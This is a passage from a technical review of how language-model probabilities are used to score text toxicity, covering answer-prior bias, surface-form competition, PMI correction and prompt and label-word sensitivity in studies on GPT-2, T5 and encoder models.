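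The same thing happens if a researcher pools scores from several prompts. Each prompt has its own b, so a harmless comment can get a higher score under one prompt than a toxic comment gets under another, even if each prompt ranks its own comments perfectly. The AUC is unaffected by the answer prior only when all the scores come from the same prompt.

Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, describe the general case by writing the true log-odds of a class as the model's log-odds plus two corrections. These are the label marginal shift, which is the same for every text, and the class-conditional shift, which depends on the text. Methods that only estimate the answer prior can supply the constant correction, which is equivalent to moving the threshold.

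Gundem and colleagues' own method also multiplies the model's log-odds by a factor w. With two classes, a positive w preserves the ranking, but a negative w reverses it and turns an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7. This can help when a model consistently gets the ranking backwards. On a five-class sentiment test, the method raised the accuracy of the instruction-tuned model Qwen2-7B from 25% to 44%, which they attribute to a negative w. They tested no base models. An AUC well below 0.5 on a toxicity test would still suggest that the model has some relevant information, but changing the threshold could not recover it.

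Correcting a model's bias toward one answer does not always reveal a usable ranking of the texts. Guo and Yuan found 45 conditions, each a combination of a model and a pair of label words, in which at least 80% of the model's answers were the same word. When they subtracted the average log-odds of the test texts from each score, the answers became balanced in all 45. They interpret this as evidence that the bias was a constant offset, but subtracting the average usually leaves a good number of scores on each side of zero, even if the scores are random. Accuracy is a better test. It recovered in 36 of the 45 conditions, so in those a constant offset had hidden a usable ranking. In the other nine, the centred scores carried no information about the text.

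### Competition between wordings

A model spreads a fixed amount of probability over every possible continuation, so different wordings of the same answer compete and each gets less than the answer as a whole. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface-form competition. In their main example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle", but the model puts much of its probability on "bathtub", which is not an option. "Whirlpool bath" can then lose to "puddle" even though the model gives a high probability to some kind of bath. Similarly, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

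A toxicity verdict can change for the same reason. Suppose the model in the running example also assigns a probability of 0.01 to lowercase "yes", 0.02 to "Definitely" and 0.005 to lowercase "no". The affirmative answers then total 0.06 and the negative ones 0.055, which gives a score of 0.52, compared with 0.375 for "Yes" and "No" alone.

Descriptive labels have more competing wordings. After a prompt that ends "This comment is", a model might give "toxic" a probability of 0.004, "offensive" 0.012, "hateful" 0.008, "harmless" 0.006 and "fine" 0.009. A researcher who compares only "toxic" with "harmless" gets a toxicity score of 0.40. Adding up the probabilities on each side before comparing them gives 0.62.

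Competition can be an ordinary part of the answer prior or something worse. Let T be the total probability of all the strings that express an answer, and let r be the share of it that falls on the label word. Then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})} = \log\frac{T_{\text{yes}}}{T_{\text{no}}} + \log\frac{r_{\text{yes}}}{r_{\text{no}}}$$

If the shares are the same for every comment, the last term is a constant that belongs to b, and the AUC is unaffected. The AUC also stays the same if a comment in lower case makes both "yes" and "no" more probable, as long as "Yes" and "No" lose the same proportion. The ranking gets worse when the loss is uneven. For example, if extremely abusive comments tend to draw "Definitely" or "Absolutely" where milder ones draw "Yes", the comments that should have the highest scores will score too low.

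There is some evidence that competition between wordings changes the ranking of comments. In *The Silent Vote*, Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026) added the probabilities of the 50 most probable tokens to those of the labels, weighted by how similar each token's internal vector is to the label's. On CivilComments this raised the AUC, which a constant shift in scores cannot change, from 0.784 to 0.882 for Qwen-3-1.7B and from 0.812 to 0.835 for Phi-4-mini.

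Three of Badhe and colleagues' example comments had the same standard score of 0.910, although their average human ratings were 0.70, 0.60 and 0.52. Adding the related tokens changed the scores to 0.76, 0.80 and 0.64, which are closer to the human ratings but still put the top two comments in the wrong order. The researchers discuss the problem only in instruction-tuned models, and both of their models are small, so the size of the effect in base models remains unknown.

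### Domain-conditional PMI

Nobody can list every string that means "toxic". Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed a correction that needs no list, called domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI). It measures how much more probable an answer y becomes when the model sees the question x:

$$\text{PMI}_{\text{DC}}(x, y) = \log\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

The "domain" text is a short string, usually the end of the prompt, that indicates the kind of answer expected but not the question. In the example above, it would be "This comment is". If "toxic" has a probability of 0.001 after those words alone and "harmless" has 0.003, then the comment makes "toxic" four times as probable and "harmless" only twice as probable, so PMI selects "toxic".

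They tested the method without demonstrations on 16 multiple-choice and classification datasets, using eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, all base models. PMI had the best or tied-best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of the datasets, depending on model size. For the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and from 63.6% to 71.4% on film reviews.

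BoolQ, the only dataset with "yes" and "no" as the answers, was one of three on which PMI didn't reliably help. PMI lowered the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3's accuracy from 58.5% to 53.5% and raised the largest model's from 62.5% to 64.0%. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.2%. Holtzman and colleagues think the questions were too hard for these models, in which case s(x) contained little information to recover.

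PMI didn't make the models less sensitive to the prompt either. Across 15 templates for the film reviews, it raised average accuracy for all eight model sizes, but it also raised the standard deviation between templates for seven of them. This may be partly because many uncorrected accuracies were close to 50%, which left little room for variation.

Holtzman and colleagues tested whether competition caused the low scores by removing it from COPA, a test in which a model chooses the more plausible cause or effect. For example, the model might choose whether a bar closed because "it was crowded" or because "it was 3 AM". They reversed the questions and compared the probability of "the bar closed" after each cause. The model then scores the same string both times, so different wordings can't compete.

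They conclude from this test that competition was the main reason for the poor results of plain probability. Their numbers support this only weakly. Reversing the questions improved plain probability's score for four of the eight models, by at most four points, and made it slightly worse for three. The largest GPT-3 scored 85.2% on the original test with plain probability, 89.2% with PMI and 83.6% on the reversed version. The reversed sentences are less natural, which could have hidden a benefit from reversing them, but PMI may also have helped mainly by removing the answer prior.

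For a toxicity score with two fixed labels, removing the prior is all that PMI can do. The difference between the PMI values of "Yes" and "No" is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{Yes}\mid x)}{P(\text{No}\mid x)} - \log\frac{P(\text{Yes}\mid x_{\text{domain}})}{P(\text{No}\mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

The subtracted term is the same for every comment, so PMI changes b and can improve accuracy but does not change the AUC. This holds for any fixed pair of answers, such as "toxic" and "harmless". The correction differs between questions only when each question has its own answer options, as in OpenBookQA.

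### A limit on what competition can do

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that a gain in accuracy doesn't show that a method has reduced competition. They define the amount of competition as the total probability of all strings that share a meaning with an answer choice, minus the probability of the choices themselves. This is hard to measure directly, but it can't exceed the probability that falls outside the answer choices. If the choices together have 90% of the probability, competition accounts for at most 10%.

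From this they derive a condition under which competition cannot have changed a prediction:

$$1 - \sum_{y} P(y\mid x) < P(y_1\mid x) - P(y_2\mid x)$$

The left side is the leftover probability, and the right side is the gap between the two most probable choices, y₁ and y₂. In the paper's example, "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be only 0.45, still below "whirlpool bath".

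With just two answers, the sum is P(y₁) + P(y₂), so the inequality simplifies to P(y₁) > 0.5. Competition therefore can't have changed a yes-or-no verdict if one label word has more than half of all the probability. The running example, with 0.05 on "No", is far below this threshold, and so are Laubrock's two Gemma 3 base models, which put at most a quarter of their probability on both words together. Failing the condition doesn't prove that competition changed the verdict, because much of the remaining probability may be on line breaks and other strings that are not answers.

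Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how often models meet the condition on three sets of multiple-choice questions. When GPT-3 Davinci saw only the question, it met the condition in at most about 7% of cases, even with eight demonstrations. When the prompt listed lettered choices and the model had to answer with a letter, it met the condition on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, in 1% of cases without demonstrations and 88% with one, so a single demonstration of the format removed most of the possible competition.

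Putting more probability on the answer choices didn't reliably improve accuracy. For two smaller base models, GPT-3 Curie and OPT-30B, accuracy tended to fall as this probability rose, with rank correlations of −0.84 for both on MMLU. For Davinci, the correlation was positive on two datasets and negative on the third, while for the tuned models FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 it was between 0.86 and 1 on all three. This is partly because a list of choices mostly teaches a model which strings are permitted, while the question helps it pick the right one. In an experiment with parts of the prompt, listing the choices without the question raised their total probability on MMLU from about 0% to 67%, on average across the models. Adding the question then raised it by only 3 points, but raised accuracy by 12.

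A toxicity prompt that ends "Answer yes or no" may therefore put far more probability on those two words without improving the ranking of the comments. For the same reason, a minimum such as Laubrock's 30% excludes scores based on very little probability but doesn't ensure that the remaining scores are accurate.

Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend that users of base models show only the question and apply a correction such as PMI, which always raised accuracy when the prompt didn't list the choices. For the strongest tuned models, they recommend listing the choices and leaving the probabilities uncorrected, since PMI generally made those models worse. This advice may not carry over to toxicity judgments, because each of their questions had its own set of answers. They note that demonstrations may have a larger effect when every question has the same set.

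### "Yes" and "No" compared with descriptive labels

The answer prior affects both kinds of label, and the test of whether one word has more than half of the probability applies to both. Competition is easier to control with "Yes" and "No", because many of the competing strings are spellings of the same word. Bhatt and Ivanova, like Laubrock, added up the probabilities of the versions with and without a space in front, and a researcher can do the same with capitals. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) instead reduces the problem by keeping formatting and spacing consistent in the prompt. Neither approach accounts for answers like "Definitely" or "Not really", but a short list would cover the most common of these.

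With descriptive labels, it is often unclear which strings should count as the same answer. "Bathtub" and "whirlpool bath" are both good answers to the question about water, but "toxic", "offensive" and "hateful" are not interchangeable. In the 2017 set of tweets, offensive language was a far more common label than hate speech. Adding the probability of "offensive" to that of "toxic" may therefore correct for competition or broaden the question, depending on the definition behind the reference labels.

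Descriptive labels are also more likely to consist of several tokens. Guo and Yuan report that Qwen3.5 splits "toxic" into "to" and "xic". A program that looks up only the first token would measure the probability of "to", which can also begin other answers. They avoided this in generated answers by comparing whole words. Correcting for length does not replace removing the prior. Scoring the complete labels and normalising for the number of tokens repaired none of the 15 conditions in which a model had nearly always chosen the same label.

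## Experiments that reword the question

In two studies, researchers asked GPT-2, a family of base models from 2019, whether text was toxic, and reached opposite conclusions. Schick and colleagues concluded that base models recognise toxicity "to a considerable degree" and that larger models are fairly robust to changes in the prompt. A year later, Wang and Chang, in *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, found that GPT-2 barely beat random guessing on similar questions and that a few words in the prompt could make a large difference to the results.

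### Self-diagnosis on very toxic and very harmless texts

Schick and colleagues tested whether a model can detect undesirable content in its own output, which they call self-diagnosis. They used four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and two sizes of T5, with 2.8 billion and 11 billion. T5 is a Google model that learns by filling in missing pieces of text. All six models were base models, because the researchers used version 1.1 of T5. The earlier public versions had also been trained on many specific tasks.

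The texts were sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts* that GPT-2 had written. The prompt template was the typical one described earlier, with "Question:" in front of "Does the above text contain". The researchers used it for six attributes that Perspective API scores: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and identity attacks. They based most of their attribute descriptions on Perspective's.

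For each attribute, they selected the 10,000 texts with the highest Perspective scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. They counted a text as positive if its Perspective score was above 0.5, but used 2,000 labelled development examples to choose the threshold for the base model's own score.

The smallest GPT-2 was no better than chance on any attribute. GPT2-XL, the largest, averaged 72.7% accuracy and a correlation of 0.51 with Perspective's scores. The larger T5 averaged 87.3% and 0.74.

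For toxicity alone, GPT2-XL's correlation with Perspective was 0.64. Schick and colleagues point out that this is similar to the 0.65 correlation between Perspective and human annotators. This comparison makes GPT2-XL look better than it should, because the two correlations come from different sets of texts, and GPT2-XL's set contained only extreme cases.

### Changes to the self-diagnosis prompt

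Schick and colleagues then changed one part of the prompt at a time. They tested the alternative descriptions only on toxicity and the other changes on all six attributes.

| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| "yes" and "no", or "true" and "false", as label words | Similar, with "Yes" and "No" slightly better for larger models |
| No quotation marks around the text | Slight drop |
| No "Question:" and "Answer:" | Severe drop for almost all models |
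| Other words in the question | Little effect, sometimes a slight gain |
| Perspective's exact description of toxicity | Very similar |
| "offensive, abusive or hateful language" | Better for smaller models, similar for GPT2-XL, worse for T5 |
| "toxic language", with no definition | Chance level for smaller models, similar for GPT2-XL, worse for T5 |

The quotation marks probably help because they show which words "the above text" refers to. Removing "Question:" and "Answer:" had a large effect, which surprised the researchers but makes sense for a model that only continues text. Without "Answer:", the model is less likely to produce an answer next, so "Yes" and "No" both get small probabilities, which may be poor evidence of whether the text is toxic.

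The results with "toxic language" suggest that the smaller models could not connect the word "toxic" with the kind of text it describes. GPT2-XL did about equally well with and without a definition. For both T5 models, the descriptions based on Perspective's wording worked best, which is unsurprising because Perspective also supplies the labels.

The threshold may explain part of this robustness. A new wording often changes the answer prior, but refitting the threshold for each prompt cancels that change before it can affect the accuracy. Schick and colleagues don't say whether they did this. If they did, their experiment shows that the ranking of the texts was fairly stable under most changes, but the accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5 could still vary a great deal. In that case, removing "Question:" and "Answer:" damaged the ranking itself, because refitting the threshold did not recover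 the lost accuracy.

On other tasks, larger models are not reliably robust to formatting. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only details such as colons, spaces, line breaks and capital letters in prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They held the one or five demonstrations in each prompt constant. They tested the base models Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and Falcon-7B, as well as some tuned models. With just ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points of accuracy.

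The gap remained in the 70-billion-parameter model. Format also affected which model looked better. When one of the two larger Llama-2 models beat the other by at least two points, a different format put the losing model ahead by at least two points 14% of the time.

In one task, the model had to say whether the stereotype or anti-stereotype in a passage concerned gender, profession, race or religion. When Sclar and colleagues required the model to write a valid answer, adding a colon after the words "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 33% to 61%. As with "Question:" and "Answer:", a small mark showing where the answer belongs had a large effect. None of these tasks used a fitted threshold, so the gaps include changes in the answer prior that Schick and colleagues' method could have removed.

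### Three wordings on human-labelled posts

Wang and Chang tested GPT-2 on three sets of human-labeled social media posts. SBIC, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, covers many kinds of offensive content, from curse words to racism. HateXplain contains hate speech, much of it against Black people, and the researchers counted only discriminatory posts as positive. The third set, which they call Civility, comes from a 2019 competition on offensive language. About two-thirds of its toxic posts target individuals and the rest target groups.

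On SBIC, three versions of the yes-or-no question gave very different macro-F1 scores.

| Question | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| "Does the above text exhibit intentional offensiveness or toxicity?" | .55 |
| "Does the above text contain very hateful, aggressive, disrespectful language?" | .47 |
| "Does the above text contain very rude, offensive, toxic, hateful, aggressive or disrespectful language?" | .35 |

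The second question uses Schick and colleagues' exact wording for severe toxicity, so poor wording can't be the main reason for the disagreement. The third adds only a few adjectives but lowers the score by 12 points.

Wang and Chang think that "intentional" helped the model and that a long list of adjectives confused it. The three questions differ in several ways, so it is hard to know which words mattered. The .35 is also close to the .33 that a model would get on a balanced set by giving every post the same answer. The third question may therefore have pushed nearly all the scores to one side of the threshold without changing the ranking much. An AUC for each question would have settled this, but the paper doesn't report any.

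The .55 was their best result from a yes-or-no question on SBIC, and they chose the best prompt for each dataset. This somewhat favours GPT-2 in the comparison with other methods, none of which need labelled training data either. The scores below are again macro-F1, and all three prompting methods use GPT2-large, which has 774 million parameters.

| Method | SBIC | HateXplain | Civility |
|---|---|---|---|
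| Random guessing | .50 | .50 | .50 |
| Word list | .55 | .49 | .65 |
| Similarity to a description | .54 | .36 | .51 |
| Yes-or-no question | .55 | .50 | .53 |
| Generative scoring | .54 | .54 | .48 |
| Generative scoring with example texts | .60 | .57 | .57 |

The word list flags any post that contains a word from two public lists of profanity. It matched the yes-or-no question on SBIC, scored one point lower on HateXplain and scored 12 points higher on Civility. Civility's posts were found using keywords, which gives a word list an advantage there. Even so, the question beat this crude method on only one of the three sets, and by only one point.

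Wang and Chang suggest that GPT-2 did poorly because developers keep toxic text out of training data. This explanation doesn't fit GPT-2 very well, since OpenAI trained it on pages linked from Reddit and warned that the model reflects the biases in its training data.

### Generative scoring

The two generative methods in the table use instructions instead of a question. They measure whether a post is more probable after an instruction to write something toxic than after one to write something harmless. For SBIC and Civility, the first instruction was "Write a text that contains ethnic slur or toxic content, or insults other people", and the second asked for a text that doesn't contain these things.

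For a post x of T tokens and an instruction y, the score is the log-probability of the whole post:

$$s(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid y, x_{<t})$$

where x with the subscript "<t" stands for the tokens before token t. If y⁺ is the toxic instruction and y⁻ its negation, the toxicity score is

$$p = \frac{e^{s(y^+)}}{e^{s(y^+)} + e^{s(y^-)}}$$

and the post counts as toxic if p is above 0.5, which means that s(y⁺) is larger than s(y⁻). Suppose a post has 20 tokens, and each has a log-probability that is 0.1 higher after the toxic instruction. The total difference is 2, and p = e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88.

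This method has no label words, so a preference for "Yes" cannot distort the result, and probability cannot be split among different wordings of the same answer. It also uses every token of the post instead of a single prediction at the end, which Wang and Chang see as its main advantage. Finally, it suits GPT-2, which was trained to predict text that may have included few yes-or-no questions about toxicity.

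But the method can have its own bias. If the toxic instruction happens to raise the log-probability of ordinary English by 0.02 per token, a harmless post of 50 tokens gets a log-odds of 1 and a score of 0.73, while one of five tokens scores only 0.52. The bias grows with the length of the post, so moving the threshold can't remove it, and it can change how posts rank.

The negated instruction is another weak point. Schick and colleagues discuss this problem in their section on making GPT-2 produce less toxic text. If someone introduces a text by saying it is not racist, readers expect it to have something to do with racism, so "the sun is shining" would be a strange continuation. An instruction to write a text without slurs may likewise make posts about race or insults more probable. Both instructions then raise the probability of the same posts, so the difference between their effects shrinks.

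Without example texts, generative scoring was no better overall than the yes-or-no question. It scored .04 higher on HateXplain, .01 lower on SBIC and .05 lower on Civility. It was also sensitive to the wording.

| Dataset | What the toxic instruction asks for | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | An ethnic slur or an insult to Black people | .54 |
| HateXplain | Hate speech | .43 |
| HateXplain | Offensive or toxic content | .39 |
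| Civility | An ethnic slur, toxic content or an insult to other people | .48 |
| Civility | Offensive or toxic content | .42 |

Wang and Chang attribute the better results to the term "ethnic slur", which specifies that the target is a group. The better prompts also differ in other ways. The best one for HateXplain names the group that the posts attack most often, which the researchers knew from studying the data. The negated instruction also rules out "toxic content", which the toxic instruction never asks for, so the two are not exact opposites.

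Adding example texts improved the results on all three datasets. Wang and Chang drew random posts from the same source, put one at a time into the prompt, and added up the scores across these prompts. The examples had no labels, so they could not show the model which posts count as toxic. Wang and Chang believe the examples helped the model imitate the style of the posts.

The examples also seem to have changed how many posts the method flagged. On SBIC, the F1 for offensive posts rose from .36 to .62, while the F1 for other posts fell from .71 to .57. Both scores moved in the same directions on the other two datasets. Flagging more posts has this effect, so the gain in macro-F1 could come from a better balance between the two answers, a better ranking, or both.

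Larger versions of GPT-2 tended to do better with generative scoring, but there was no clear trend for the yes-or-no question. In the mistakes that the researchers show, the model missed cruel jokes that contain no offensive words. It also flagged a server's log of a failed password as toxic, along with a sad post about spending New Year's Eve alone, which contained a swear word.

### How testing only on extreme texts raises the scores

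Schick and colleagues' test sets left out every text in the middle of Perspective's range. *RealToxicityPrompts* has about 100,000 entries, so the 20,000 texts in each test set are roughly the top and bottom tenth by Perspective score. The omitted 80% contain the ambiguous cases, on which a base model and Perspective are most likely to disagree.

A simple model gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that Perspective's scores and the base model's scores both follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of ρ over all texts. Keeping only the top and bottom tenth of Perspective's scores multiplies their standard deviation by u ≈ 1.80, while the part of the base model's score that has nothing to do with Perspective varies as much as before. The correlation among the remaining texts is

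$$r = \frac{\rho u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2u^2}}$$

so a modest correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.49 just from the choice of texts. Solving the formula for ρ gives an estimate of what Schick and colleagues would have found with all the texts. If Perspective's scores divide those texts into two equal halves, the expected accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

| Model | Correlation, extreme texts (reported) | Correlation, all texts (estimated) | Accuracy, extreme texts (reported) | Accuracy, all texts (estimated) |
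|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.51 | 0.31 | 72.7% | 60% |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.52 | 87.3% | 67% |

Perspective's scores do not follow a normal distribution, so these estimates are rough. But the same approximation predicts accuracies of about 72% and 85% on the extreme texts, close to the reported ones, which suggests it is roughly right. By this estimate, selecting extreme texts accounts for about 13 of GPT2-XL's 23 percentage points above chance and 20 of T5's 37.

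When ρ is zero, r is also zero and accuracy stays at 50%, so the selection cannot create agreement on its own. The larger models did recognise something that Perspective measures, but the test made it look easier to recognise than it is in ordinary text.

### Human labels, fixed thresholds and smaller models

Perspective's labels also make the 2021 results look better than they would with human labels. Schick and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate 100 texts by GPT2-XL, using the same question they put to the models. Perspective labeled 69% of the texts toxic, while the workers labeled only 39% toxic. The workers agreed only moderately with each other, so a perfect score against human labels isn't possible.

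*You Only Prompt Once* (He, Zannettou and colleagues, 2023) measured Perspective's accuracy on five balanced datasets with human labels, including SBIC and HateXplain. At a threshold of 0.5, accuracy averaged 70.5%, even with the best-performing Perspective attribute chosen for each dataset. A base model that copied Perspective perfectly would thus score 100% on Schick and colleagues' test and about 70% on these datasets.

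The same method can estimate the effect on GPT2-XL. If the model agrees with people only as far as it agrees with Perspective, its correlation with human ratings on ordinary texts would be about 0.31 × 0.65 = 0.20, and its accuracy would be between 56% and 57%. The larger T5's accuracy would be 61%. The true values could be higher, because a base model may be right about some texts that Perspective gets wrong. But extreme texts and machine labels together could explain most of the difference between 72.7% accuracy and a result near chance.

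He and colleagues also tested two sizes of GPT-2 and three sizes of T5 with the question about "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language". They don't say which version of T5 they used, so those models may not be pure base models. The table gives averages over the five datasets.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | .489 | .067 | .111 |
| GPT2-large | .499 | .090 | .145 |
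| T5-small | .486 | .107 | .165 |
| T5-base | .490 | .114 | .169 |
| T5-large | .540 | .800 | .630 |
| Always "Yes" | .500 | 1.000 | .667 |

Four of the models answered "No" to almost everything, while T5-large usually answered "Yes". T5-large's F1 was far higher, but its accuracy was only four to five points higher. Always answering "Yes" would have given an even higher F1.

The low recall suggests that a fitted threshold would have helped, though not on every dataset. GPT2-large's precision and recall on SBIC imply that it flagged 8.6% of the toxic posts and 5.3% of the harmless ones, so its scores carried some information. On HateXplain, it flagged 6.6% of the toxic posts and 11.6% of the harmless ones, so the problem at that point in the ranking was the order of the scores as well as the threshold.

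The choice of metric further widens the gap between the studies. On SBIC, GPT2-large's accuracy was .516, but its macro-F1 works out at only about .41 because macro-F1 penalises one-sided answers. That macro-F1 is within the range Wang and Chang found for their three questions on the same corpus, so the two teams seem to agree about GPT2-large despite using different wordings.

Model size matters too, but it can't explain the whole disagreement. The best result in the 2021 study came from a T5 with 11 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as GPT2-large. However, Schick and colleagues reported 72.7% for GPT2-XL, which is only twice as large as GPT2-large.

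He and colleagues also replaced the question with a learned prompt. They put a series of adjustable vectors in front of each post and trained them on labelled examples without changing the language model. These vectors act like words in the prompt but don't correspond to any actual words. GPT2-large's average accuracy rose from .499 to .791. On SBIC, its accuracy reached .845, compared with .696 for Perspective.

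The learned prompts did much better than the ordinary question, so GPT2-large contained information that could separate the posts, and the ordinary question did not bring it out. But the prompts had also learned from the labels, which for SBIC covered about 93,000 training posts. Some of what they learned was specific to each dataset. With T5-base, prompts trained on one dataset were 51% to 71% accurate on the others, compared with 74% to 84% on their own.

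### Replications

The closest replication of the 2021 study had weaker results. In *Diagnosing and Debiasing Corpus-Based Political Bias and Insults in GPT2*, Kumar, Ma and Zeligson (2023) tested GPT2-XL with the same question, selected extreme texts in the same way and fitted a threshold. They added insults and political bias to the original six attributes.

| Attribute | Accuracy | Correlation |
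|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | .68 | .43 |
| Severe toxicity | .67 | .31 |
| Sexually explicit | .67 | .40 |
| Threat | .62 | .31 |
| Identity attack | .61 | .15 |
| Profanity | .66 | .39 |
| Insult | .72 | .49 |
| Political bias | .63 | .32 |

The attempt to repeat the original test used the same model and question but gave lower results. On the six attributes that both studies cover, average accuracy was 65%, compared with 72.7% in the original, and average correlation was 0.33, compared with 0.51. Kumar and colleagues think the dataset had changed and now included text from GPT-3, which might be harder for GPT-2 to classify. Another possible reason is that they collected new scores from Perspective, which Jigsaw had retrained in the meantime.

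Yi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models*, tested self-diagnosis on GPT2-large and on Llama-2-7B, a base model from 2023, and included texts that weren't extreme. They needed self-diagnosis for a method that makes models write less toxic text. They also fitted the thresholds, using 1,000 or 1,500 validation texts.

Their accuracies were much higher than those of Schick and colleagues, but their correlations with Perspective were low. Across six attributes, accuracy was between 88% and 99% for GPT2-large and between 88% and 98% for Llama-2-7B. The correlations were 0.01 to 0.27 for GPT2-large and 0.12 to 0.23 for Llama-2-7B. For profanity in one group of texts, GPT2-large had an accuracy of 94% and a correlation of 0.01.

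This is probably because most of these attributes are rare in ordinary texts. If 6% of texts contain profanity, a threshold that no text reaches gives 94% accuracy, and fitting the threshold for accuracy will tend to select it. The correlations are more informative, and they are far below the 0.51 that GPT2-XL reached on extreme texts. Some of that difference could come from using a different model and different texts, since Llama-2-7B was judging replies to provocative questions. Even so, one would expect low correlations once the ambiguous texts are put back.

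Yi and colleagues also compared Llama-2-7B's answers with the labels from Llama-Guard, a model tuned to classify whether a reply is safe given the question. The answers matched the labels only 59% of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, Llama-Guard classifies 58.4% of Llama-2-7B's replies as toxic, so always answering "Yes" would have matched about as often.

Two tuned models with seven billion parameters gave very different results on the same test. Vicuna was 71% accurate, with a correlation of 0.47, while Llama-2-chat was 37% accurate, with a correlation of 0.10. Llama-Guard classified 50.2% of Vicuna's replies and 27.6% of Llama-2-chat's as toxic, so always giving the more common answer would have been about 50% accurate for Vicuna and 72% for Llama-2-chat. Vicuna did clearly better than this and Llama-2-chat much worse. Tuning a model for conversation therefore doesn't reliably improve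 its answers to this kind of question. But each model judged its own replies, so part of the difference may come from the replies themselves.

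## Experiments that change the label words or the definition

A researcher can change only the class names in a prompt, for example from "hateful" and "polite" to "toxic" and "respectful". Each pair has its own answer prior, and a new word can also change what the category means. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Webson and Pavlick that prompted models were far more sensitive to the label words than to the instruction.

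### Twenty-five pairs of label words

Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy (2023), in *Respectful or Toxic?*, tested label words on eight hate-speech datasets. They put "This text is" after each post and checked which of two words the model gave a higher probability of coming next. They used five words for hate (harmful, abusive, offensive, hateful, toxic) and five for its absence (respectful, kind, polite, neutral, positive), which makes 25 pairs.

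The models were five versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. None had instruction tuning, but all are encoders, which process a whole text at once and are not trained to predict the next word. They are therefore not base models in the usual sense, and their results are only indirect evidence about base models.

Averaged over all models and datasets, the best pair was "respectful" and "toxic", with a macro-F1 of .427. The seventh-best pair had .410, and the researchers don't list the rest. Individual models' scores vary much more with the choice of words than these averages do. For each dataset, the table shows the best encoder and pair, followed by the same encoder's score with "respectful" and "toxic".

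| Dataset | Encoder | Best pair | Macro-F1, best pair | Macro-F1, "respectful"/"toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSHP | RoBERTa-base | positive/hateful | .642 | .275 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | RoBERTa-large | positive/hateful | .703 | .362 |
| Dynabench | RoBERTa-large | positive/harmful | .552 | .361 |
| Gab Hate Corpus | RoBERTa-large | positive/hateful | .569 | .414 |
| 2017 tweets | RoBERTa-large | positive/hateful | .553 | .409 |
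| HateXplain | RoBERTa-large | polite/toxic | .553 | .461 |
| MLMA | DeBERTa-base | polite/hateful | .529 | .491 |
| HatEval | BERT | polite/toxic | .598 | .597 |

The gap ranges from almost nothing to 37 points. The last column may not show the worst pair, so the spread between best and worst is at least this large. The pair with the best average is not the best in any row. A researcher without labelled posts couldn't know which pair to pick, because the best scores come from trying every combination and checking it against the labels.

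Changing the label words can raise macro-F1 without making a model much better at recognizing toxicity. In Dynabench, 54% of the entries are hateful, so always answering "toxic" would give a macro-F1 of .351, almost the same as RoBERTa-large with "respectful" and "toxic". With "positive" and "harmful", the model's macro-F1 rises to .552, mostly because its answers are balanced between the two labels instead of one-sided. The F1 scores for the two classes imply an accuracy of only about 55%, and always answering "harmful" would be right 54% of the time.

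The .703 on Measuring Hate Speech is better evidence, because a method that ignores the text can't be expected to score above .50. This dataset was relatively easy, though, because it left out ambiguous comments. Each comment has a continuous hate score, and the researchers labelled those above 0.5 as hateful and those below −1 as harmless, and excluded the rest. The paper reports no AUCs, so it isn't clear whether scoring with "respectful" and "toxic" ranked the comments badly, or ranked them well but strongly favoured one word. Correcting for the word priors would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

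Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues then tested the label words "respectful" and "toxic" on two instruction-tuned models, mT0 and FLAN-T5, prompting them to classify each text as one or the other. Macro-F1 over the eight datasets averaged .57 for mT0 and .67 for FLAN-T5, compared with .43 for the five encoders with the same words. FLAN-T5's training had included toxicity detection, so its score is weak evidence about instruction tuning in general.

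mT0's lead over the encoders also depends on the label words. With the best encoder and word pair for each dataset, the average is .59, slightly higher than mT0's. This comparison favours the encoders because it uses the best of 125 combinations, while mT0 was tested with only one pair, which the researchers had chosen for the encoders. Still, it means that changing the label words can matter as much as switching from an encoder to a tuned model.

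### Synonyms, order and longer labels

Li, Zhao and Scarton (2024) compared labels more systematically in *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*. They varied the labels on nine datasets for stance classification, in which a model decides whether a text supports or opposes a claim, and later added two topic-classification datasets. None of these tasks concerns hate or toxicity, and all the models were instruction-tuned. The main ones were Flan-T5-xl (3 billion parameters) and the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

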